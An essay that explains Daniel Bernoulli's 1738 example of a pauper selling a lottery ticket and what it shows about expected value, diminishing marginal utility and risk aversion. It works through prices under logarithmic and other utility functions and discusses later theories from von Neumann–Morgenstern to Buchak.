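# Bernoulli's pauper with a lottery ticket and diminishing marginal utility

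## What did Bernoulli's example say, and which rule was it aimed at?

Bernoulli's pauper is a thought experiment about the value of a gamble. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli (1700–1782) put it near the start of a Latin paper, *Specimen theoriae novae de mensura sortis*, which the Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg printed in 1738. A very poor man gets a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man could sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, although it was worth 10,000 by the standard calculation of the day. He also thought a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. He concluded that the worth of a gamble depends on how much good the money would do the particular person, and then argued that an extra ducat does less good the more one already has. Economists call this second idea diminishing marginal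 utility.

### The rule of expected value

Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, translated into English by Louise Sommer, opens with the rule that Bernoulli wanted to replace. Under that rule, one adds up the payments in all the equally likely cases and divides by the number of cases. In modern terms, the result is the expected value, which is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. The ticket is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats.

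The rule began as an answer to the question of how gamblers should fairly divide the stakes when they break off a game partway through, which Blaise Pascal, Pierre de Fermat and Christiaan Huygens took up in the 1650s. Huygens wanted to know the fair price at which he could sell his place in such a game, as Kennefick recounts in *Roman Law on the Just Price in Nicolaus Bernoulli's Mathematics* (2025). Teira sets out Huygens's proof in *A note on the normative dimension of the St. Petersburg paradox*. Two players with equal chances each put in a stake x and agree that the winner will give the loser a sum b and keep the rest, a. Since the pot holds 2x, a = 2x − b, and therefore x = (a + b)/2. If a = 20,000 and b = 0, the game has the same prospects as Bernoulli's ticket, and a place in it costs 10,000 ducats, provided that both players pay the same amount.

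Bernoulli singled out that proviso in §2, where he observed that all the proofs of the rule rest on a single hypothesis: since there is no reason to award more to one expectant party than to the other, each must get an equal share. The Latin, which Agnoli and Piccolo (2008) quote beside their Italian translation in *Presentazione di una nuova teoria sulla valutazione del rischio*, sounds like legal language. Sommer's English, in which the two parties expect to have their "desires" fulfilled, loses that tone. Under this hypothesis, only the terms of the gamble count, and nothing about the persons themselves matters, including what they own or need.

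### Two verdicts of unequal strength

In §3, Bernoulli asks whether a poor man with a lottery ticket will value his chance at 10,000 ducats, and whether he would be ill-advised to sell it for 9,000. "To me it seems that the answer is in the negative," he writes. He is also "inclined to believe" that it would be unwise of a rich man to turn the ticket down at 9,000. A beggar in §5 takes in ten ducats a year, so the prize of 20,000 ducats equals two thousand years of begging.

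Bernoulli says that the poor man *may* sell the ticket, not that he must or that he would be making a mistake if he kept it. The rich man, however, does make a mistake if he refuses to buy it. This asymmetry is not peculiar to the English translation. In Raoul Charreton's French translation, made directly from the Latin, Bernoulli (1985), *Esquisse d'une théorie nouvelle de mesure du sort*, the poor man does not seem to take "une mauvaise résolution", a bad decision, by selling, whereas the rich man would go against his own interest by refusing. Agnoli and Piccolo's Italian translation has the same asymmetry.

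Even the weaker verdict conflicts with the expected-value rule, under which anyone who sells at 9,000 gives up 1,000 ducats of expected value. A holder's selling price is the smallest sure sum for which he would give up the ticket, and a buyer's buying price is the most he would pay for it. If selling at 9,000 is not a mistake, a sensible poor man's selling price is 9,000 or less, and if refusing to buy at 9,000 is a mistake, a sensible rich man's buying price is above 9,000.

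Only the poor man breaks the old rule. The rich man follows it when he buys the ticket for 9,000, which is less than its expected value. The example still needs him, because without him one could keep an impersonal rule and just lower the values it sets, say to four fifths of each ticket's expected value. That rule would excuse the poor man's sale, but it would equally excuse a rich man who declined to buy, and Bernoulli thinks that such a man has no excuse.

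Written out, the argument is this:

1. A very poor man who holds the ticket would not be ill-advised to sell it for 9,000 ducats.
2. A rich man would be ill-advised to refuse to buy it for 9,000 ducats.
3. So the ticket is worth at most 9,000 ducats to the one and more than 9,000 to the other.
4. A rule that ignores the persons puts the same value on the ticket for both.
5. So no rule that ignores the persons can be right, and the expected-value rule ignores them.
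6. The price of a thing is the same for everyone, but the utility it yields depends on the circumstances of the person.
7. So the value of a gamble must rest on utility.

Anyone who accepts the two verdicts must accept the argument through line 5. The step from there to line 7 is less secure, because poor and rich people might differ in ways other than what money does for them, such as how much they dislike uncertainty itself, and the first five lines don't rule that out. Bernoulli fills the gap with a claim he considers beyond doubt, that a gain of a thousand ducats matters more to a pauper than to a rich man.

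To explain why the pauper values the ticket at less than 10,000 ducats, Bernoulli needs more than the claim in §3 that the same gain does a pauper more good than a rich man. Suppose every ducat did the pauper twice as much good as it does the rich man, the twenty-thousandth as much as the first. Half the prize would then do him half the good, and he would value the ticket at 10,000 ducats like everybody else. For him to value it at less, the second 10,000 ducats must do him less good than the first 10,000. This is diminishing marginal utility in the strict sense. If one draws utility against wealth, the curve keeps rising but gets flatter, which makes it concave. Bernoulli only approaches this assumption in §3, but he makes it from §5 onwards, where he follows a single person who grows richer by tiny steps.

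### From price to benefit

The new rule, in §4, averages the utilities of the possible gains, weighted by their probabilities, where the old rule averaged the gains themselves. The result is the gamble's expected utility. The value of the gamble is the sure gain that has the same utility. This last step converts units of utility into ducats, which the man with the ticket needs to know its price.

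Suppose a gain of nothing has a utility of 0 and a gain of 20,000 ducats has a utility of 100, so the ticket has an expected utility of 50. If a sure 6,000 ducats also has a utility of 50 for the poor man, the ticket is worth 6,000 to him, and he gains by selling it for 9,000. With a concave curve, the ticket is always worth less to him than its expected value of 10,000 ducats, because the first 10,000 add more than half of the 100 units of utility. Such a person is risk-averse, meaning he prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value.

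If the utility curve is a straight line, a utility of 50 corresponds to exactly 10,000 ducats, and the old rule holds as a special case, as Bernoulli points out in §8. The rule also holds very nearly for someone whose wealth is vast compared with the prize, because a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight (§9). This is how the theory accounts for the rich man. None of this depends on the logarithmic curve that Bernoulli goes on to recommend.

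"Utility" is Sommer's word for the Latin *emolumentum*, which Bernoulli never defines. Teira derives the Latin word from a verb for grinding, so it would first have meant the miller's payment, and later any advantage or profit. Latin writers often used it interchangeably with *lucrum* (gain), so Teira resists reading it as a psychological quantity as opposed to cash. The blog post *l'usage* (2019) objects more simply that the word means "benefit", and adds that the nearest thing to "utility" in Bernoulli's paper is the French *usage*, from a letter by the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer that Bernoulli quotes with approval.

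Economists helped with the English wording. A reader's comment at Economics in the Rear-view Mirror, under *St. Petersburg. Daniel Bernoulli's paper, Latin original. 1738*, gives extracts from the files of *Econometrica*, the journal that published the translation. The statistician L. J. Savage was among those who recommended the project in 1951, and the economist William Baumol later "polished it up a great deal". The choice between "utility" and "benefit" hardly matters for the argument of §3, where either word would work. It matters more when one asks whether utility numbers measure how good an outcome is for a person or how strongly the person prefers it. "Benefit" suggests the first reading, while a modern economist will probably take "utility" in the second sense.

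### The game that came before the ticket

Bernoulli's thinking began with the St Petersburg game, not the lottery ticket. His cousin Nicolas Bernoulli, a mathematician and lawyer, posed the original version with a die, in a set of problems he sent to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in Paris on 9 September 1713. Cramer later simplified it to a coin. Peter tosses the coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The chance that the game ends on the nth throw is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so every possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected value. Because there is no limit to the number of throws, the expected value is infinite. Yet Nicolas wrote that no person of good sense would give even 20 coins to play.

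*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (Bernoulli, 2013), Richard Pulskamp's English translation of the letters, contains several rival explanations. In February 1714, Nicolas held that very small probabilities should be treated as zero. He suspected that this applied to big lotteries with one or two great prizes, so that the just value of a single ticket would be less than its share of the pot. On 21 May 1728, Cramer proposed that mathematicians value money by its quantity and sensible people by the use they can make of it. Nicolas objected that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are morally certain of losing, and that they never ask whether one huge sum is much better than another. Cramer answered that he had wanted a reason that would persuade himself and had not tried to guess what moves most people.

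Daniel at first pointed to the small chance that the game lasts beyond 20 or 30 throws, and in January 1731 he also considered how much the other player could afford to pay. On 4 July that year he sent Nicolas a draft of the new theory. He learned only from Nicolas's reply that Cramer had had the idea before him, and he printed long extracts from Cramer's letter at the end of the paper.

The ticket is a much cleaner example than this game. Someone who finds the game's infinite value absurd can blame the tiny probabilities, the limit on what Peter can pay, or infinity itself. None of these applies to an even chance of 20,000 ducats, so anyone who agrees that the poor man may sell at 9,000 needs a different reason.

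### Nicolas Bernoulli's objection

Nicolas replied on 5 April 1732, calling the theory "most ingenious" but denying that it solved the problem. He wrote that the question was how much one player owes another, in justice or equity, for the advantage the other grants him, not what use or pleasure a person gets from a sum of money. If two players bet equal sums on equal terms, the game is fair, even though by Daniel's theory the pleasure of winning may not match the sorrow of losing. Nicolas had put the point more sharply in February 1730, when he asked what A must pay to be released without playing if he is bound to play the game once with B.

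Nicolas also had an example about debts. If someone lends 1,000 coins to a dealer who has a one-in-ten chance of going bankrupt, the loan is worth 900 coins, and two loans of 500 to two such dealers are also worth 900 in total. Splitting the money is wiser, since the chance of losing everything drops from 1/10 to 1/100. But Nicolas considered this a fact about prudence, which people knew without the new theory and which did not change the worth of the loans.

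In the printed paper, Daniel reported the objection in a milder form. He wrote that Nicolas did not object to the theory for a man weighing his own prospects, but thought the case different when a third person has to assess them as a judge would. Daniel answered that he had dealt with this in §2. There he grants that the highest judges could lay down a finding, but adds that the matter calls for advice rather than judgment (*non iudicia sed consilia*, in the Latin that Teira quotes). According to the editorial notes to the French translation, this passage is probably a reply to Nicolas, in which case Daniel added it after seeing the letter.

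Nicolas had a point, which the ticket can illustrate. Suppose that a clerk accidentally burns it before the draw and a court has to set the compensation. If the court went by what the ticket was worth to its holder, a rich man would get more than 9,000 ducats, while the pauper would get at most 9,000 for the same ticket because he was poor. That is hard to accept as just. It would also have gone against the legal thinking in which Nicolas had trained. Kennefick explains that a just price required equality between what each party gave and received, and could not vary with their social status. In his doctoral thesis of 1709, Nicolas had argued that lawyers should stop exempting sales of chances from this requirement, because mathematicians could now calculate what a chance was worth. Even so, the pauper could not have had his sale undone, because the Roman rule gave a remedy to someone who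 sold land for less than half its just price, and 9,000 is well over half of 10,000.

So the expected-value rule survives as a rule of fair exchange, at least for gambles like the ticket. But fairness alone does not lead to the figure of 10,000. It requires a price that is the same whoever the parties are, and a market price would meet that requirement too. By the sixteenth century most writers took the just price to be the market price, and in a town full of paupers the ticket might sell for much less than 10,000. Reaching the full sum also requires Huygens's game between equals. In the St Petersburg game the rule fails even for its original purpose of fair exchange, as Nicolas said in 1714, because no judge would order A to pay an infinite sum to get out of the game.

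None of this supports the rule as advice to a single person, and Daniel attacked it as advice. His attack depends on the two verdicts, and his only support for them is his own sense of the case: "to me it seems", "inclined to believe", "if I am not wrong". He claims in §17 that his propositions "harmonize perfectly with experience", but he reports no sale of any such ticket. He also doesn't say how much money either man has. Without those two sums and a definite utility curve, nobody can tell whether, under his own rule, the poor man should accept 9,000 ducats for the ticket and the rich man should pay it.

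## How much is the ticket worth to a poor man and to a rich one?

Two other people in Bernoulli's paper can stand in for the poor man and the rich man. The beggar in §5 has wealth of 100 ducats, and a man in §6 has 100,000 ducats, which bring him 5,000 a year. Bernoulli chooses a logarithmic utility curve. He never works out a price for the ticket, so the prices below are derived from his rule.

### From small gains to a logarithm

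In §5, Bernoulli assumes that a very small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. An extra ducat then does a person half as much good when he has 200 ducats as when he has 100. Bernoulli considers this assumption "highly probable" but allows for rare exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom.

In §10 he turns the assumption into a formula. Let x be a person's wealth, y his utility and b a positive constant. A tiny gain dx adds utility

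dy = b dx/x.

If the person starts with wealth a, adding up all the tiny gains between a and x gives

y = b log(x/a).

The gain in utility depends only on the ratio of the new fortune to the old one, so going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to 200,000. The constant b sets the unit of utility and cancels out of every price.

Bernoulli argues for the assumption in §6 by comparing the man who has 100,000 ducats with one who has 100,000 half-ducats and an income of 5,000 half-ducats. He thinks it clear that a half-ducat means as much to the poorer man as a ducat does to the richer one, and infers that a whole ducat does the poorer man twice as much good. But this does little more than restate the assumption. If a ducat did the poorer man only 1.4 times as much good, marginal utility would still diminish, and the utility curve could be a square root instead of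 a logarithm.

Now suppose that someone with wealth a holds the ticket. He will end up with either a or a + 20,000 ducats. His selling price S is the sure sum that gives him the same utility as this even chance:

log(a + S) = ½ log a + ½ log(a + 20,000),

and therefore

S = √(a(a + 20,000)) − a.

The square root is the geometric mean of the two fortunes he may end up with. Bernoulli states this rule in words in §12. One adds each gain to the person's wealth, multiplies the results together (each as many times as there are cases that produce it), takes the root whose degree is the total number of cases, and subtracts the original wealth.

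Winning would multiply the beggar's wealth by 201. A sure sum that multiplied it by √201, or about 14.2, would be worth as much to him as the ticket's even chance of winning. That sum would raise his wealth from 100 ducats to 1,418, so his selling price is 1,318 ducats. For the man with 100,000 ducats, winning would multiply his wealth by only 1.2. The equivalent sure sum would multiply it by √1.2, or about 1.095, so his selling price is 9,545 ducats.

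The verdict in §3 was only that a poor man *may* sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats. With logarithmic utility, the beggar would make a bad mistake by refusing. He would even be wrong to turn down 1,400 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, and someone who accepts the verdict about 9,000 might well be reluctant to accept that.

### The buyer's price

A buyer has to pay before the draw, and he doesn't get the price back if he wins. If he has wealth w and pays B, he ends up with either w − B or w + 20,000 − B ducats. His buying price is the B at which this prospect is exactly as good as keeping his w ducats:

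(w − B)(w + 20,000 − B) = w²,

which gives

B = w + 10,000 − √(w² + 10⁸).

Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, defines the two prices by the same comparisons for any utility curve. With the logarithm they come out as follows, in ducats:

| Wealth apart from the ticket | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,318 | 99.5 |
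| 1,000 | 3,583 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 7,321 | 5,858 |
| 100,000 | 9,545 | 9,501 |

Bernoulli remarks in §19 that what a buyer should pay for a gamble differs somewhat from what it would be worth to him if he already owned it, and that the difference is tiny for a wealthy person. The last row confirms this. For the beggar the difference is enormous, because a beggar who holds the ticket is already much better off than one who doesn't, and because nobody with logarithmic utility will pay his entire wealth for something that may turn out worthless. Even the 99.5 ducats is a rather formal result, since the beggar's wealth consists mostly of his ability to beg, which he can't hand over to a ticket seller. The example avoids this difficulty because the poor man obtains his ticket "somehow" and only has to decide whether to sell it.

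Bernoulli concludes that a poor man should sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats and a rich man should buy it at that price. A holder with wealth a is indifferent when a(a + 20,000) = (a + 9,000)². This simplifies to 2,000a = 81,000,000, so he should sell if his wealth is below 40,500 ducats. A buyer with wealth w is indifferent when (w − 9,000)(w + 11,000) = w², so he should buy if his wealth is above 49,500 ducats.

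The two thresholds differ by exactly the price of the ticket. A buyer with 49,500 ducats chooses between keeping them and having 40,500 ducats plus the ticket. A holder with 40,500 ducats has the same choice, because selling would leave him with 49,500. The gap equals the price for any utility curve, not only the logarithm. Someone between the thresholds, with 45,000 ducats for example, should neither sell the ticket for 9,000 if he has it nor buy it at that price if he doesn't.

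By this rule, the "very poor fellow" of the example needn't be poor, since even a man with twice the prize in the bank should sell. The buyer must be quite rich, though. Bernoulli's man with 100,000 half-ducats (50,000 ducats) only just qualifies, because the most he should pay for the ticket is about 9,010 ducats.

The beggar and the man with 100,000 ducats both gain if the ticket sells for any price between 1,318 and 9,501 ducats. If they agree on 9,000, the beggar has a certain 9,100 ducats instead of a prospect worth 1,418 to him. The rich man ends up with either 91,000 or 111,000, which is as good to him as a sure 100,504, so he gains the equivalent of 504 ducats. The trade creates no money, but both men gain because the risk reduces the rich man's expected utility much less than the beggar's.

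### Why nobody has nothing

If a = 0, the formula gives a selling price of zero. A man with no wealth would sell an even chance of 20,000 ducats for a farthing. This is because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no prize could make up for even a small chance of ending up with nothing.

Bernoulli avoids this problem by defining wealth to include anything that can satisfy a want, above all the capacity to earn. A beggar who takes in ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty ducats on condition that he never beg or earn again, since he would starve once he had spent them. If he would accept no less than a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats. If a man pressed by creditors would want a thousand to accept the same condition, his wealth is a thousand, even though in ordinary language he owns less than nothing. In this sense, Bernoulli writes, only someone who is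 starving to death possesses nothing.

The definition of wealth greatly affects the price. Under Bernoulli's definition, the beggar would sell the ticket for 1,318 ducats and the debtor for 3,583. If the beggar counted only a single ducat in his pocket as his wealth, he would sell for 140. Bernoulli forgets his definition in §19, where he works out what the St Petersburg game is worth to a man who owns "nothing at all" and gets two ducats. The calculation works only because that game always pays at least one ducat, whereas the ticket may pay nothing.

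### The merchant's cargo

Bernoulli worked out a similar example with figures in §15. Caius, a merchant in St Petersburg, is having goods shipped from Amsterdam that he can sell for 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Usually, five out of a hundred ships are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the expected loss is only 500, and Caius thinks the price outrageous.

An uninsured cargo is a lottery ticket that pays 10,000 rubles with a probability of 95% and nothing otherwise. If Caius insures it, he has 9,200 rubles for certain, so he in effect sells this ticket for 9,200, which is 300 less than its expected value. With other wealth of x, he is indifferent when

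(x + 10,000)¹⁹ x = (x + 9,200)²⁰,

which gives x = 5,043, approximately. If he has less than that, he should insure.

The insurer in effect buys the same ticket for 9,200 rubles, which Bernoulli finds sensible only for an insurer with a fortune of at least 14,243. He obtains this figure "without additional calculation" by adding 9,200 to 5,043, just as the buyer's threshold for the lottery ticket is the holder's threshold plus 9,000. At a premium of 600 rubles, the thresholds are 20,478 for the merchant and 29,878 for the insurer, which differ by 9,400. Insurance is the more persuasive example because merchants really did pay more than the expected loss, and Bernoulli can explain why this was sensible for both them and the insurers.

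### The slip in §7

Bernoulli's general rule for buyers, in §7, contains a mistake. He writes that the largest sensible stake is the one whose loss would cost as much utility as the gamble can be expected to bring. But he measures the utility of the prizes from the buyer's full wealth, as though a winner had not paid for his ticket. For the lottery ticket and a stake P, this amounts to

½ log((w + 20,000)/w) = log(w/(w − P)).

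For a rich man with 100,000 ducats, P, the most he should pay for the ticket, is 8,713. He would therefore be right to refuse it at 9,000, and Bernoulli would be wrong to say he should buy it. A buyer would need about 133,400 ducats, instead of 49,500, before he should pay 9,000.

In *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, Ole Peters shows that the rule can give absurd results. Because the utility curve is concave, paying a dollar reduces utility by more than receiving a dollar adds, so by this rule nobody should pay a dollar for a dollar. A man with 10,000 ducats would double his wealth by receiving a sure 10,000. Under the rule, he should give up at most half his wealth in exchange, so he should refuse to pay more than 5,000 ducats for 10,000 ducats in cash.

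Bernoulli may have been thinking of an even bet in which a player either gains one sum or loses another. Because the gain and the loss are equally likely and occur in different outcomes, their utilities do have to balance. He applies the rule of §7 to such a bet in §14 and gets the right answer. His equations for the insurer in §15 and for the buyer of the St Petersburg game in §19, where he subtracts the price from every prize, are also correct. Peters admits that the §19 equation is right but takes it for an approximation to the rule of §7. Bernoulli, however, gives it as the equation that determines the price. He approximates only its solution, by substituting the value of the game to someone who already has it.

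Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, treat the rule of §7 as a separate criterion, which Laplace replaced with the correct one in 1814 without saying so. In the blog post, Peters blames the mistake for a lot of later confusion in economics, but Peters (2011) calls it "insignificant in his context", meaning Bernoulli's. That seems right for the ticket, because the poor man stakes nothing, so the mistake doesn't affect his selling price, and replacing one equation corrects the rich man's price. Peters's deeper disagreement is about the logarithm, which he interprets as the growth rate of wealth over time rather than as utility.

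### Why diminishing marginal utility is not enough

A concave curve guarantees that everyone values the ticket at less than 10,000 ducats. It does not guarantee that a rich man values it more highly than a poor one. Take the exponential utility u(x) = −exp(−x/10,000), where x is wealth in ducats. Marginal utility diminishes at every level of wealth, and quickly: a ducat adds almost 22,000 times as much utility at a wealth of 100 as at 100,000. With the logarithm, the factor is only 1,000. Yet the selling price of the ticket solves

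exp(−S/10,000) = ½(1 + exp(−2)),

and wealth doesn't appear in the equation. Both men would sell for 5,662 ducats, and neither would pay more than that. Extra wealth multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor and so leaves every comparison between them as it was.

With this exponential curve, a gain of a thousand ducats matters far more to a pauper than to a rich man, as Bernoulli says in §3, yet the rich man is still right to refuse the ticket at 9,000. The curve is also a counterexample to Bernoulli's claim in §9 that the old rule is nearly right for the very rich. Even when 20,000 ducats is small compared with a man's fortune, the curve bends as much over that range, relative to its slope, as it does for a pauper.

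Cramer's theory, which Bernoulli found so similar to his own, doesn't produce the contrast either. In his letter of 1728, Cramer took the value of money to be proportional to the square root of its amount, and he applied this only to the prizes, not to the player's total wealth. The ticket then has an expected utility of ½√20,000, or about 70.7, and squaring this gives a value of 5,000 ducats for everyone. The contrast returns if the square root is applied to total wealth. The selling price is then exactly halfway between 10,000 ducats and the logarithmic price, at 5,659 for the beggar and 9,772 for the man with 100,000, and a holder should accept 9,000 only if his wealth is below 16,000. Both curves can therefore produce the contrast, but the thresholds depend heavily on which one is used.

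The important quantity is how strongly the curve bends relative to its slope. Absolute risk aversion measures this as −u″/u′, where u′ is marginal utility and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. Yaari recounts in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty* that the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt independently developed the measure in the early 1960s. For the exponential curve above, absolute risk aversion is 1/10,000 at every level of wealth. For the logarithm, u′ = 1/w and u″ = −1/w², so absolute risk aversion is 1/w, which is a thousand times greater for the beggar than for the man with 100,000 ducats.

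When a gamble is small compared with a person's wealth, its selling price is lower than its expected value by about half the variance times the person's absolute risk aversion. The ticket's variance is 10⁸. For the rich man, whose wealth including the ticket's expected value is 110,000 ducats, the difference is about 455 ducats, which gives the correct price of 9,545. For the beggar, the same approximation gives 5,050 instead of 1,318, because the ticket is far too large compared with his wealth.

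Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, proves that, for concave utility, the buying and selling prices of every gamble rise with wealth exactly when absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, and stay the same exactly when it is constant. Nielsen (1997), in *Monotone Risk Aversion*, explains that the condition can also be stated without mentioning utility: anyone who accepts a gamble at one level of wealth would accept it at every higher level. For a single ticket and two particular men, it is enough that the utility curve bends less, relative to its slope, over the rich man's possible fortunes than over the poor man's.

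Arrow thought it reasonable to suppose that absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer, but diminishing marginal utility doesn't imply this. Yaari notes that Arrow's hypothesis rules out quadratic utility, a concave curve for which absolute risk aversion rises with wealth. With that curve, a rich man would value the ticket at less than a poor man would.

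## Is refusing a gamble the same thing as diminishing marginal utility?

All the prices above come from a utility curve. The arithmetic is the same whatever the curve measures, but whether the curve explains the pauper's choice depends on what it measures. If utility measures how good money is for him, diminishing marginal utility can explain why he sells the ticket, because the second 10,000 ducats would do him less good than the first. If utility is only a scale constructed from his choices among gambles, a concave curve describes his aversion to risk without explaining it.

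Bernoulli wrote about benefit. Until the early twentieth century, most people took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure, according to the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. In economics today, "utility" officially means the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, as the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*. One thing has more utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. Economists also use the word to mean the person's good, and Broome blames this double use for serious mistakes.

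### A scale made out of choices

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build a utility scale from preferences among gambles. Suppose a gain of nothing has a utility of 0 and a gain of 20,000 ducats has a utility of 1. To find the utility of 9,000 ducats, we offer the pauper a choice between a sure 9,000 and a chance of winning 20,000, and vary the chance until he doesn't mind which he gets. If that happens at 85%, the utility of 9,000 ducats is 0.85. (Bernoulli's logarithm gives about this figure for a beggar with 100 ducats.) A man who prefers 9,000 ducats to the ticket's even chance of 20,000 would need a chance above one half to be indifferent, so 9,000 ducats must have more than half the utility of the prize. If he is risk-averse about every gamble, his utility curve must be concave, because this method can represent his risk aversion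 only through the shape of the curve.

It works only if his preferences satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. He can compare any two gambles (completeness). If he likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, he likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C in his ranking, he likes some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B (continuity). And if he prefers A to B, he prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the two gambles are otherwise alike (independence).

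Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function if and only if his preferences satisfy their axioms. The function is fixed apart from its zero and its unit, like a temperature scale. So we can say that the first 10,000 ducats add more utility than the second 10,000, but this describes which gambles he would accept. A curve derived from a few of his choices predicts many others, but it doesn't give his reason for any of them.

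The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. Arrow noted that one could square every number on the scale and then say that the person maximises the expected square root of the new utility. If a man's utility on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is the square root of his wealth, his utility on Arrow's squared scale is his wealth. Every ducat then adds the same amount of utility, but he still sells the ticket at the same price.

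Some economists are content with a utility scale that only represents choices. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, object that such a scale can neither explain a choice nor guide one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Bernoulli's theory as advice, as he intended. If the pauper's utilities come from his choices, he can't consult them to decide whether to sell his ticket.

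Bengt Hansson tells a story about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a favourite book. The gambler refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk averse, but the gambler replies that this is nonsense, because he has no use for a second copy. Someone else might refuse the same exchange simply because they dislike gambling. The two refusals look the same, but only the gambler's is due to diminishing marginal value.

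### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Even if utility measures how good money is for the pauper, he still needs a rule for weighing a possible gain in good against a possible loss. Bernoulli takes the average, which assumes that a prospect is exactly as good for a person as the expected amount of good it brings. Broome calls this assumption "Bernoulli's hypothesis." It implies that one unit of good for certain is no better than an even chance of two units or none. On this view, risk to the pauper's money matters only through its effect on the expected amount of good.

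The hypothesis makes a large difference to the price. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What’s in a u?*, show how to separate the value of money from the attitude to risk without giving up expected utility. They imagine a second commodity, a yardstick, which a person can trade against money when no risk is involved. These trades measure the value f(m) of a sum of money m. If the amount of the yardstick someone has never affects that person's choices among money gambles, the utility function must have the form

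u(m) = g(f(m)),

where g is either a straight line or an exponential curve with a constant α that measures the attitude to pure risk. Bernoulli's hypothesis amounts to α = 0.

If the value of money is logarithmic, as Bernoulli thought, but α = 1, the person also dislikes risk to the good itself. Utility is then −1/m, where m is total wealth, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The beggar's selling price for the ticket falls from 1,318 ducats to 99. The selling price of the man with 100,000 ducats falls from 9,545 to 9,091, and he would still pay 9,000 for the ticket, though only just. Both selling prices fall even though any sum of money does each of them as much good as before.

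Broome finds the hypothesis implausible on its face. If the good of a day were the number of hours spent thinking about philosophy, one hour for certain might well be better than an even chance of two hours or none. He suspects that many economists accepted the hypothesis because they confused two meanings of "utility". People who obey the axioms are by definition neutral about risk to their "utility", and if "utility" also means good, they seem to be neutral about risk to their good too.

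A better argument for equating refusal with diminishing marginal utility is that we have no natural unit of good, so perhaps a larger amount of good is just one that counts for more when we weigh it against others. If it is better for the pauper to take 9,000 ducats than to keep the ticket, then losing the 9,000 counts for more than gaining a further 11,000, and one may conclude that the first 9,000 would do him more good than the next 11,000. As Broome says, this argument is weak by itself, because the ticket might be worse merely for being risky.

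A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 strengthens the argument. In Broome's version, it assumes that the axioms hold both for what is better for each person and for what is better overall. It also assumes that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. It follows that one can measure overall goodness by adding up people's utilities. Imagine two beggars with 100 ducats each, whose interests count alike. Giving each of them 9,000 ducats is better than giving 20,000 to one and nothing to the other if

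u(9,100) + u(9,100) > u(20,100) + u(100).

Dividing this inequality by two gives the condition for a single beggar to sell the ticket at 9,000. The same numbers determine what one man should risk and how to share money between two, which makes it much more plausible that they are amounts of good.

One can still object that sharing between two people raises a question of fairness that one man's gamble doesn't, so it is surprising that the two cases should always agree. Broome answers that anyone who rejects the agreement must say which of Harsanyi's premises is false. That is a fair demand, but the theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis. Someone who thinks equality matters can accept the sum of utilities and still hold that utility is a concave function of good, if good can be measured in some other way.

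### A miser with the ticket

The theories that depart most from Bernoulli attribute the dislike of risk to how a person combines the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives their typical example, a miser who likes each coin as much as the last but would give up a guaranteed sum only for a chance at a very large gain.

In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) described people of this kind by replacing von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of probabilities, with one that concerns mixtures of payments. As the Experimental Economics Center (2006) states his theorem, a gamble is valued by giving a weight to the chance of getting more than each level of payment, then adding up the weights over all levels. With the ticket, the chance of getting more than any given sum below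 20,000 ducats is one half. If a chance of one half has a weight of 0.4, the ticket is worth 0.4 × 20,000 = 8,000 ducats.

The philosopher Lara Buchak allows the utility of money to curve as well. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, set out in a book of 2013, a rational person has probabilities, utilities and an attitude to risk, which a function r of probability represents. For someone with wealth w, the value of the ticket is

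u(w) + r(½) × (u(w + 20,000) − u(w)).

The person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r. Expected utility is the special case r(p) = p. When u is a straight line, wealth cancels out, so with r(½) = 0.4 everyone's selling and buying prices are again 8,000 ducats.

If a plain dislike of risk leads both men to give the same reduced weight to the ticket's even chance of winning 20,000 ducats, their choices at a price of 9,000 depend on whether that weight is above or below 0.45. Below 0.45, neither should want the ticket, so the pauper sells and the rich man refuses to buy. This matches Bernoulli's judgment about the pauper but not about the rich man, who he thought should buy. Above 0.45, both should want the ticket, so no single weight fits both judgments. The pauper's sale, the half of the story people remember, therefore does not favor diminishing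 marginal utility over a plain dislike of risk. The support comes from the contrast with the rich man.

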